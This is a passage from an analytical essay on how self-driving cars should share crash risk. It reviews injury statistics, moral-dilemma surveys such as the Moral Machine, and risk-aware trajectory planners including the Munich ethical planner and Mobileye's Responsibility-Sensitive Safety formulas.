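miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so M is about 136 million. One fatal crash raises the requirement to 215 million miles, and three raise it to 352 million.

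Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so Waymo could show a lower rate only if it had been involved in no more than one, whoever was to blame. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because it says it has too few miles for a significant result. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a fleet would need 844 million miles without a failure to show a death rate half that of human drivers, with a safety factor of two. If pedestrians died in one fatal crash in five, a fleet would need 680 million miles without a pedestrian death just to show that its pedestrian death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

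Waymo and IIHS both excluded freeways, so none of the street figures apply there. At freeway speeds a car needs much more room to stop, and the people outside it are more often road workers and stranded drivers than pedestrians at a crosswalk. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving therefore doesn't contradict a low injury rate in the city.

An average injury rate can hide the danger in work zones, even on roads that the data cover. Suppose that one in every 10,000 miles driven is in a work zone, and that a car is 100 times as dangerous there as elsewhere. The extra danger would raise the car's overall injury rate by only 1 per cent, far too little to notice among the 182 injury crashes in Waymo's data.

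## What people say they want the car to do

Injury statistics can show that a fleet of self-driving cars hurts fewer people than human drivers do, but not whether people would accept how the fleet divides the remaining risk. Psychologists have tried to find out by asking people, usually about a car that is about to kill someone whatever it does.

### Approving of one car and buying another

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans about such cases in six online surveys. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded the roughly 10% who failed a simple question about the scene they had just considered. Most ratings used a scale from 0 to 100.

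| Survey | People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, with a family member aboard? | Median 50 if it protects passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | How would you share 100 points among several algorithms? | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own (medians) |
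| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy the car? | Median 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

Respondents thought it right for a car to kill its passenger to save ten people, and they wanted others to own that car, but they were less keen to buy it themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Suppose that a passenger-protecting car reduces its passenger's risk by 1 unit and adds 3 units to people outside. Each person is safer riding in one, but if everyone does, and everyone spends as much time outside such cars as in them, each person's total risk rises by 2 units.

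Carmakers sell to the people who will ride in the car, not to the pedestrians it might hit. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp argue in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that this gives manufacturers a reason to program a selfish distribution of risk. Joo and Kim's 2023 online study, summarised in *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), found that people would pay extra for a car that puts passengers first. The incentive is probably weaker for robotaxis, because the operator owns the whole fleet and faces claims from everyone its cars injure, and passengers can't inspect how the car weighs their risk against other people's.

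A law could remove the incentive, but it might also put buyers off. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, that passenger-protecting cars would kill 20 if everyone used them, and that death-minimising cars would kill 19. If 60 per cent of people switch to passenger-protecting cars, 52 people die each year. A law requiring death-minimising cars would then increase deaths if it deterred more than about one in 80 of those buyers. If death-minimising cars would kill only 10, the law could deter up to one buyer in nine without increasing deaths. The argument against regulation therefore depends on how many lives the rule would save, which the surveys did not measure.

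The purchase ratings are weak evidence of what people would buy. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and Mechanical Turk workers don't represent the whole country. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinions at the start of a new public issue might not last.

### Forty million choices

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used an online game in ten languages. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and the player chooses which of two groups it kills. The scenarios differed in nine ways, including the number of characters, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

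The researchers separated the nine influences by measuring how much more often players spared characters with an attribute than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else. The difference for age was 0.49, so players choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred humans to animals and more lives to fewer.

People showed a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers, the preference most relevant to how a robotaxi distributes risk. Awad and colleagues thought it too weak to matter much for policy. A laboratory study with 34 participants, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, found a clearer preference for pedestrians, so its strength may depend on how the study is set up.

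Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had a slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

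Players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who cross illegally. A planner that followed local opinion would therefore give less protection in those countries to someone crossing away from a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe was.

The players chose to visit the site, so their 40 million answers may not reflect what each country's population thinks. More answers from the same kind of volunteer would not correct this.

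### Choosing at the wheel

Some researchers put people in a driving simulator because written dilemmas leave out most of what a driver sees and feels. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, says the greater realism may make the data more useful to engineers.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, analysed the choices of 189 people in Germany who wore virtual-reality headsets. Each participant drove along a foggy road at a constant 36 kilometres per hour. Figures appeared in both lanes, and the participant had four seconds to pick a lane with the arrow keys.

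In one study of 189 participants, at most 12 hit the larger group when one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other. Participants mostly spared children rather than adults, and most would drive onto a sidewalk and kill one person there to save several on the road.

In another test, one lane led off a cliff and the other held between two and seven adults. Faulhaber and colleagues report that about half of the participants consistently chose the cliff, even when the other lane held only two adults. In the model that best fitted all participants' choices, people switched to the cliff once the group reached five.

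Participants appeared more willing to sacrifice themselves here than in the purchase ratings, but driving off a virtual cliff put them in no danger. Some also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone it hit, so those who drove into the group may have chosen to injure others rather than die themselves. Participants could not brake. Their average age was 24, and two-thirds were men.

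### The dispute over dilemmas

The missing brake is close to what critics such as the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich and the psychologist Julian De Freitas object to. They argue that real drivers almost never face such dilemmas, that the dilemmas treat outcomes as certain, and that they distract from ordinary caution. Some researchers who use dilemmas partly agree. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* accepts that dilemmas largely exaggerate a car's everyday decisions, and recommends studying questions such as how aggressively a car should overtake. *‘That’s just weird’*, a 2025 interview study, reports that scholars still disagree about whether self-driving cars will face such choices at all.

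Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan replied in 2019 with the example of a bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision but does more harm to a pedestrian. If fitting bull bars to every car in a country saved 10 occupants a year and killed 30 more pedestrians, the design would move risk from occupants to pedestrians. This would be true even though no driver chose between them and no investigator could say which pedestrians would otherwise have lived. Software that keeps a car slightly closer to cyclists can also shift risk from one group to another across millions of trips.

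This is a good answer to the objection that dilemmas are rare, because the trade-off it describes occurs on every trip. But critics are right that better handling of rare emergencies would not prevent many injuries. Waymo's figures imply about 26 pedestrian injury crashes per billion miles. If a true dilemma arose once in a billion miles, even a perfect rule for it would affect only one crash over that distance, while lowering speeds enough to prevent a tenth of the ordinary crashes would avoid two or three. Ordinary caution still requires ranking harms, because somebody has to decide how much delay to passengers or danger to following traffic to accept for it.

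The objection about certainty is harder to answer, because people's choices between certain deaths don't show how they want a car to handle small risks, even though small risks add up to certain deaths across a fleet. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) compare a one-in-two risk that one person dies with a one-in-three risk that two people die. The first risk has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67) but a higher chance that someone dies, so a person who would always save two lives over one could reasonably pick either.

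The transport researcher Noah Goodall treats the problem as risk management, in which a car weighs the probability and severity of harm in every manoeuvre. This approach covers uncertainty and ordinary driving, and treats the dilemma as an extreme case. It does not determine how bad each harm is or whether harm to a passenger should count the same as harm to a cyclist, so people's views still matter, but researchers have to ask about small risks.

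### Small risks, light poles and yellow lights

Krügel and Uhl surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 Germans. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. They knew that the chance of a collision was very small, that it was lowest in the middle, and that any collision would kill everyone involved.

On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They moved it about 2.2 steps for each extra passenger in that vehicle when the self-driving car was empty, and 1.6 when they imagined themselves inside, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they imagined themselves inside, they therefore accepted a slightly higher chance of their own death to protect a larger group. In a follow-up, 92 per cent of participants correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so most had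 probably understood the added risk.

This suggests that people in the 2015 surveys wanted self-protection partly because death was certain. Earlier experiments support this. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) found that most people would program their car to save five pedestrians over its driver, but that the perceived risk of injury affected the choice. Participants in both studies could choose to protect others without giving anything up themselves. Krügel and Uhl also asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy, which may explain part of the difference.

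Respondents gave the cyclist only slightly more room than a car with one person in it, and the difference was not statistically significant. But in the survey, every collision killed everyone involved, which removed the main reason for giving a cyclist more room: a cyclist is normally more likely to die in a collision than someone in a car.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) included property in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and gave each of them 24 choices between two actions by a car, with doing nothing as a third option. The actions differed in physical and psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm, which included damaged roads and toppled light poles. They then fitted a weight to each level of each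 attribute.

In the low-stakes scenarios, people gave injuries more weight than property damage, but both mattered. Going from no injury to a minor one, such as a small fracture, lowered an option's score by 1.12 points. Going from minimal damage to toppled poles lowered it by 0.20, and going from minimal damage to large-scale destruction lowered it by 0.66. A minor injury therefore counted about 5.6 times as much as toppled poles and 1.7 times as much as large-scale destruction. The damage category also included pollution, so neither ratio reflects property damage alone.

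Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, used realistic driving scenes, such as a parent on the school run reaching a yellow light. Across versions, the parent was caring or abusive, stopped or sped up, and arrived safely or had a minor crash. The drivers were human, so the results apply to self-driving cars only indirectly. In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10, some after reading a description and others after watching a video.

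| Average rating by ethicists | Read a description | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver kept the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver broke the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

Readers were much harsher when a collision followed, but viewers hardly distinguished between the two outcomes. In a second experiment, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. They preferred rule-following and safe arrivals, though the driver's character affected their ratings far more than either did. So the strong concern with outcomes that people show in dilemma studies doesn't reliably carry over to everyday driving. Participants in this study and the Dutch one weren't asked to divide a small risk between passengers and pedestrians, so neither study tests the generosity Krügel and Uhl found.

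### Why an answer is not a weight

An engineer could still try to build these preferences into an objective. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, cite the simulator study by Faulhaber and colleagues as evidence that most road users prefer minimising total risk, a principle their own planner uses. A preference for saving more people supports that principle in general terms, but it doesn't provide the numbers a planner needs.

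People's answers depend on how the question is presented. The ethicists' verdict on breaking a traffic rule reversed between text and video, so a weight for legality fitted to the text answers would have the wrong sign for the video answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, challenged the Moral Machine's finding that people want cars to value some lives above others. They ran several studies in a different format and concluded that the trolley-style choice had produced the apparent preference.

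Even a stable answer may fit several weights. Going from one passenger to five in the fuller vehicle moved the empty car about nine steps in the survey by Krügel and Uhl. Suppose that each step multiplies the chance of hitting that vehicle by e^(−k) and the chance of hitting the other by e^k. If W is the weight on the fuller vehicle relative to the other, the best position is d steps from the middle, where

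W = e^(2kd)

With d = 9, W is about 5 if k is 0.09, which would mean participants were counting every life equally. If k is 0.03, W is only 1.7, which would mean they were giving the larger group much less weight than equal counting would. On a real street, danger changes with distance in some other way, so an engineer who copied the nine steps there would be giving the car a different preference from the participants'.

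The Dutch study lacks the comparison a planner needs most. Gros and colleagues never offered a choice between a severe injury and a minor one, because they expected severe harm to outweigh everything else. Their model picks the option in the less severe group. On a real road, both options usually carry some small chance of death, and the rule can't be used to compare a one-in-a-million risk of a death with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fracture. Some fitted weights are also implausible. In the severe scenarios, briefly crossing into a bus lane lowered an option's score by more than speeding by 10 to 20 kilometres per hour. This is probably noise from a small sample, but a planner using these weights would treat the lane crossing as worse.

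People also disagree, so someone must choose how to combine their answers. In the earlier example of the lorry and the cyclist, the car moved away from the cyclist if the weight on the cyclist's harm was above 0.3. Suppose that 60 per cent of people want a weight of 0.1 and 40 per cent want 1. The average is 0.46, so the car gives the cyclist more room. The median is 0.1, so the car drives closer to the cyclist. The choice of method changes who bears the risk, even though both methods count every answer equally.

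Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgments of a representative sample could count as a form of public agreement. They draw on contract theories of ethics, under which imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it. A popular vote would at least include people who never buy or ride in the cars. But someone who voted for more protection and was outvoted has not consented to the average. In their sample, 78 per cent drove at least twice a week, and nobody was under 18 or over 69. This excluded children, who are among the pedestrians the cars put at risk.

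## Planners that count the risk to everyone

A car can share out risk the way people say they want in surveys only if its planner estimates the risk to each person. Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built such a planner. It estimates the risk that each possible trajectory poses to everyone nearby, discards those that are too dangerous, and follows the best-scoring one that remains.

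### From a trajectory to each person's risk

The planner starts from a reference path along the road and generates trajectories by varying the car's final speed and its final sideways distance from that path. Five distances and five speeds, for example, give 25 trajectories. Each trajectory covers two seconds. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) reports that planning further ahead took more computing time without significantly improving the driving.

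A neural network predicts where each nearby road user will go, using a map and up to two seconds of past movement. For every tenth of a second, it gives the most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. The collision probability is the share of that spread in which the road user would touch the car.

The harm from a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes a person's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel, the change for A is

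Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The square root is 10, so the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 metres per second. The car's changes by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5. A second formula converts the change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

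H is the probability of an injury rated 3 ("serious") or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The term c_area accounts for where on the vehicle the impact falls. In the records, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team therefore made the two sides equal.

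The model ignores age, sex and damage to property. It also treats a death and a serious fracture as equal harms, because both pass the threshold. H stays slightly above zero even when Δv is zero. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two stationary objects don't collide. But a car that hits a pedestrian barely changes speed, so the model assigns its occupants a little harm they would not suffer.

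The planner multiplies probability by harm to get each person's risk at each moment, then keeps the highest value over the two seconds. It can therefore assign a cyclist the same risk whether the car comes close for an instant or stays alongside the whole time.

### A ceiling on risk

The planner sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It must choose from the best level that contains any trajectories. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however long the delay.

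The planner chooses the valid trajectory with the lowest sum of risk, comfort and travel-time costs. If no trajectory is valid, it minimises the risk cost alone.

When it checks the car's own risk against the limit, the planner combines the dangers from all the other road users:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…

The planner combines the separate risks to the car's occupants, so three risks of 0.01 give 0.0297. It does not do this for anyone else, because the car has too little information about the other dangers they face.

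Geisslinger and colleagues did not set a value for the limit. A follow-up, *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making*, made a first attempt at setting one by comparing self-driving cars with other ways of travelling. It also found, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, that lower limits can reduce risk. A limit of zero would achieve nothing, though, because practically every trajectory on a busy street would exceed it and the planner would still have to choose among them by risk cost.

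### Four terms for sharing it out

The risk cost has four terms. The total-risk term is the average of everyone's risks. The equality term is the average difference between the risks of any two people. The worst-off term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The responsibility term gives less weight to people who caused the danger.

Suppose a car can either pass a cyclist closely or leave more room, and leaving more room puts its only occupant at some extra risk. The risks in this example are made up.

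| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Average risk | 0.006 | 0.0045 |
| Difference between the two | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A selfish planner, which counts only the occupant's risk, takes the close pass. The total-risk and equality terms both favour the wide one.

At the same speed, the worst-off term is equal for both passes, because either could do the cyclist the same harm. Slowing down lowers the term, but moving over does not. Harm is a much larger number than risk, so the planner raises it to a power γ to bring it into a similar range. With γ at 8, a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.004.

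Geisslinger uses three invented choices to show why no single term is enough. In each, option 1 is better by one term, but option 2 is better by the other two, and he expects many people to prefer option 2.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Term that picks option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | Total risk |
| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other | Equality |
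| Certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | Worst-off |

The second row shows that the equality term works badly alone, because it rates the greatest possible harm to both people as better than a small risk to one.

Adding the three terms with equal weights favors option 2 in the first two rows and option 1 in the third. With γ at 1, option 1 has the lower total in the third row, 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.25, against 0.5 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.5 for option 2. A larger γ widens the gap. With γ and the other two weights at 1, option 2 wins that row only if the worst-off term's weight is below 0.375. When the principles conflict, the result therefore depends on their weights.

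### A misprint and a missing division

The responsibility term multiplies each person's risk by a number r, from 0 for no responsibility to just under 1, and adds up the results:

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + …

The planner subtracts this from the cost. In the preprint, the formula for the risk cost instead subtracts w_B J_B, the total-risk term, which would cancel that term completely. The surrounding text shows that Geisslinger and colleagues meant w_B J_R. The dissertation prints a corrected version, in which n is the number of road users:

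J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The division by n matters as much as the correction. With it, the first and last terms combine into

(w_B / n) × [(1 − r₁)R₁ + (1 − r₂)R₂ + …]

Every person's risk then keeps a positive weight, because r is always below 1. Without the division, that weight in these two terms would be w_B × (1/n − r), which is negative whenever r exceeds 1/n. Among ten road users, a cyclist's risk of r = 0.2 would have a weight of −0.1 × w_B, so these terms would reward the car for putting that cyclist in more danger.

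Even in the corrected version, averaging over road users makes one person's risk count for less when more people are included. If a cyclist with a risk of 0.01 is one of two road users, and the other is safe, the total-risk term is 0.005. With 18 more people who are in no danger, it falls to 0.0005. The equality term also shrinks by a factor of ten. The planner would still choose the same trajectory if only these terms mattered, but the cyclist's safety now counts a tenth as much relative to the passengers' travel time and comfort.

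### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one and with a standard one that did not consider risk. They tested all three in 2,000 scenarios on city streets, rural roads and motorways, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous.

Most of the risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk put everyone in less danger than the standard one. The highest risks to third parties, especially vulnerable road users, were lower with the risk-sharing planner than with the selfish one. The car's own highest risks were similar with both. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than the car's occupants because a collision does them more harm.

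The accidents in the simulation support this less clearly, because total harm to third parties was similar under the selfish and risk-sharing planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the accident result deserves more weight than the researchers give it. The planner minimises risks that its own model calculates, so lower calculated risks show mainly that the optimisation works, whereas accidents also depend on where the other road users actually went.

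The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left out the responsibility term and weighted the remaining terms equally. The risk cost did not include property, so the test provides no evidence of how the planner would trade damage to a parked car against a small risk to a person. The university, TUM (2023), said it would next test the software on the street in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

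### Danger from the other road user's side

A self-driving car may have its next move planned exactly while the driver beside it doesn't know what it will do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that passes through a slower driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The manoeuvre may look safe from the car's position but dangerous from the other driver's.

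Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each nearby road user. One is the risk to the car, given its uncertainty about what the road user will do. The other is the risk to the road user, given their uncertainty about what the car will do. An egoistic version of the planner minimises the first, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two.

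Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where vehicles merge and 65 recorded on an American motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic version and three times with each of the other two, setting the road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate and high.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the risk to the car itself by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic version had the highest total risk. Compared with the collective version, it put the car in considerably more danger but didn't consistently make others much safer.

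At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited. At a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other road users could predict its movements well, but slowed and took a larger gap when they could not. Even so, the average distance it travelled in each type of scenario was at most 1.2 per cent shorter than the egoistic car's.

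These numbers measure how predictable the car was more than how fragile the people around it were. The team's severity estimates changed little when they switched perspectives, and they expect a better estimation method to show larger differences. They also chose the uncertainty levels by hand, because models of how other people predict what a car will do are still at an early stage. The other road users did not react, and the results don't separate out pedestrians or cyclists.

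The Munich planner's harm formula gives the pedestrian a speed change 20 times the car's, but the planner uses the same collision probability for both. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that it accounts for none of the differences between road users' risks, which is right about collision probability but too strong overall.

### Training a policy on the same terms

Li and Okhrin used reinforcement learning to train a policy with the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms from the Munich work, but left out responsibility. The policy chooses a target speed, a position on the road and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional software then plans a smooth path and steers along it.

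The three terms make up the measure of risk that training tries to keep below a fixed limit. Dangerous moments are rare, so the policy could learn almost entirely from uneventful driving. To prevent this, Li and Okhrin stored its past experiences and more often replayed those where its estimates of future reward or risk had been most wrong. They adjusted the balance between reward errors and risk errors as training went on. They also gave the network a memory of recent traffic.

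The researchers trained three driving policies on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars and tested them on 75 others. The "ethical" policy used all three terms, the "selfish" one counted only the car's own risk, and the "standard" one had neither a risk cost nor a limit.

| Average risk in the test | To others: ethical | To others: selfish | To the car: ethical | To the car: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
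| Limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| Limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

The standard policy's risks were 0.398 to others and 0.082 to the car. In one scenario, the standard policy tried to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road despite a queue of oncoming traffic, while the ethical policy stayed behind the cyclist.

At the two lower limits, the ethical policy was safer for the car as well as for others. Li and Okhrin explain that avoiding a conflict protects both sides. This is probably part of the reason, but the limits may also have given the ethical policy an advantage. For the close pass in the earlier example, the selfish cost would be at most 0.002, while the ethical cost with equal weights would be 0.014 before adding the worst-off term. The same limit is therefore much stricter for the ethical policy, which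 could make it more cautious overall.

The objective also needed the right training method to work. Li and Okhrin retrained their policies without the memory, and then without the selective replay. In five of the six resulting comparisons, the ethical policy put other people at more risk than the selfish one.

The way they calculate collision probability is a more serious problem. The program first checks whether the car and the other road user would overlap on their most likely paths. If not, the probability is zero, so the close pass and the wide pass would both count as riskless. If they do overlap, the probability is

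P = e^(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between their centres, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose the side of the car is going to clip a pedestrian whose centre comes within 1 metre of the car's. With an uncertainty of half a metre, D is 2 and P is 0.14. With a more precise prediction, uncertain by only a quarter of a metre, D is 4 and P is 0.0003. The collision has become more certain, but the calculated probability has fallen by a factor of 400. The risks in the table are therefore best read as rough scores for comparing policies, not as chances of injury.

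Li and Okhrin also assumed reliable perception. They calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people actually took, with some random noise added, so the training signal contained information that no car on the road would have.

### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk limit to a social consensus among all road users, but they also call user choice an important requirement. An owner could not make the planner favor their own safety by changing w_B, w_E and w_M, because the terms they weight treat everyone's risk alike. But raising the weight on travel time or the maximum acceptable risk could make the car pass a cyclist it would otherwise have stayed behind, without the cyclist having any say in the change.

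*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) objects to the planner itself. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection as being that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The three invented choices confirm that the principles can conflict. In their later book, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public must settle such questions. Hölzer's review of the book, *Enter Technico* (2025), quotes their phrase "we the people have to decide".

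Geisslinger tried to obtain the weights from people directly. His Ethical Vehicle Experiment, a public online survey, asks about simplified choices between risks and calculates values of w_B, w_E and w_M for each participant. It follows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that people judge fairly when they don't know which position they will occupy. Each answer becomes an inequality that rules out some combinations of weights. In the third of his invented choices, for instance, someone who picks option 2 shows, with γ at 1, that

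0.4 w_M < 0.05 w_B + 0.1 w_E

Enough answers narrow the weights to a small range, but each question has to set the terms against each other. Asking about the close and wide passes would reveal nothing about the balance between total risk and equality, because the wide pass is better on both.

Geisslinger used the answers to set his planner's weights. He could do this because his questions use the same quantities as the planner, whereas the weights from the Dutch survey of injuries and toppled light poles did not fit a planner's calculations. But he aimed for only about 200 volunteers, and people who choose to visit a website may not represent everyone on the road. The three weights also leave out the choices where the interests of owners and cyclists conflict most directly, such as how much delay to accept for safety.

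### Whether passengers would accept it

People in the American surveys were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them, but these planners impose a much smaller burden on occupants. In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the collective version raised the car's own risk by less than 9 per cent. If a passenger's chance of serious injury were one in a million per trip, an increase of that size would add less than one in ten million.

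The German survey by Krügel and Uhl suggests that many people would accept a small extra risk to protect a larger group. But Krügel and Uhl did not ask which car people would buy, so the survey is better evidence for making risk-sharing a rule for every car than for expecting buyers to choose it when they could buy a car that puts its occupants first.

### Whether the car would punish mistakes

Geisslinger acknowledges that the responsibility term could look like a punishment for pedestrians who break the rules. He prefers to describe it as a duty to avoid collisions, like the one right-of-way rules already impose. According to the preprint, the term might also discourage people from counting on a car to stop and stepping in front of it.

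The planner assigns responsibility by calculating where each road user can physically and legally go. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner holds that road user responsible. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing outside a crosswalk, so a strict version of this rule could have given her safety less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. The rule also wouldn't deter a young child from running into the road.

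In the two-pass example, the close pass scores better on the total-risk and responsibility terms combined once the cyclist's r exceeds 0.6. The equality term is not reduced for the cyclist's responsibility, and the wide pass still scores better on it. With equal weights, the planner chooses the wide pass even when the cyclist is almost entirely to blame. It could choose the close pass only if w_E were less than a seventh of w_B.

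The term also helps pedestrians in one respect, because it gives drivers of heavy vehicles a small responsibility for the danger they bring to the road, however well they drive. An engineer could keep that part and set r to zero for everyone on foot. The car would still obey right-of-way rules, but it would not give a pedestrian's injuries less weight because the pedestrian had made a mistake.

### When the probabilities are wrong

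A planner that gives everyone's risk equal weight can still favor the car's occupants if it underestimates the danger to people outside. Suppose the prediction network gives too high a probability to the cyclist riding straight on, and so puts the cyclist's risk at a tenth of its true value.

| With the cyclist's risk underestimated | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 0.002 | 0.004 |
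| Cyclist's estimated risk | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Average risk | 0.0015 | 0.00225 |
| Difference between the two | 0.001 | 0.0035 |

Both terms now favour the close pass, although the cyclist's true risk there is still 0.010. The limit on acceptable risk uses the same estimate, so it may not catch the error.

This has happened with the Munich team's own prediction network. Tolksdorf and colleagues used it in their simulations and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident, especially about the first moments. They replaced its output with a simpler forecast whenever a predicted movement exceeded an acceleration limit. This check doesn't catch predictions that are physically plausible but wrong.

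The worst-off term is less sensitive to such errors because it uses harm without probability. It could still slow the car near a cyclist whose movements the network had misjudged. But none of the terms can include someone the car has not detected. In Santa Monica, this kind of planner would have calculated no risk to the girl while the SUV hid her, so it would not have slowed for her until she emerged.

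## Fixed priorities in software and in law

If a planner weighs danger against delay, a long enough delay can justify a small increase in someone's risk. Some engineers and lawmakers have tried to prevent this by fixing priorities in advance. They either forbid certain risks or rank harms, so that no amount of inconvenience can outweigh an injury.

### A formula for a safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the best-known rules of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper came from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It turned the legal duty of reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where its view is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without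 causing another.

They then turned the rules into formulas. To avoid hitting the car in front, a car needs enough room to stop even if that car brakes hard and its own software takes ρ seconds to respond. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate by up to a while it is responding, and then brakes by at least b_min. It assumes that the car in front brakes by no more than b_max.

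If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2, b_min at 4 and b_max at 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 40 metres. Once the actual gap falls below that, the car behind has half a second to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

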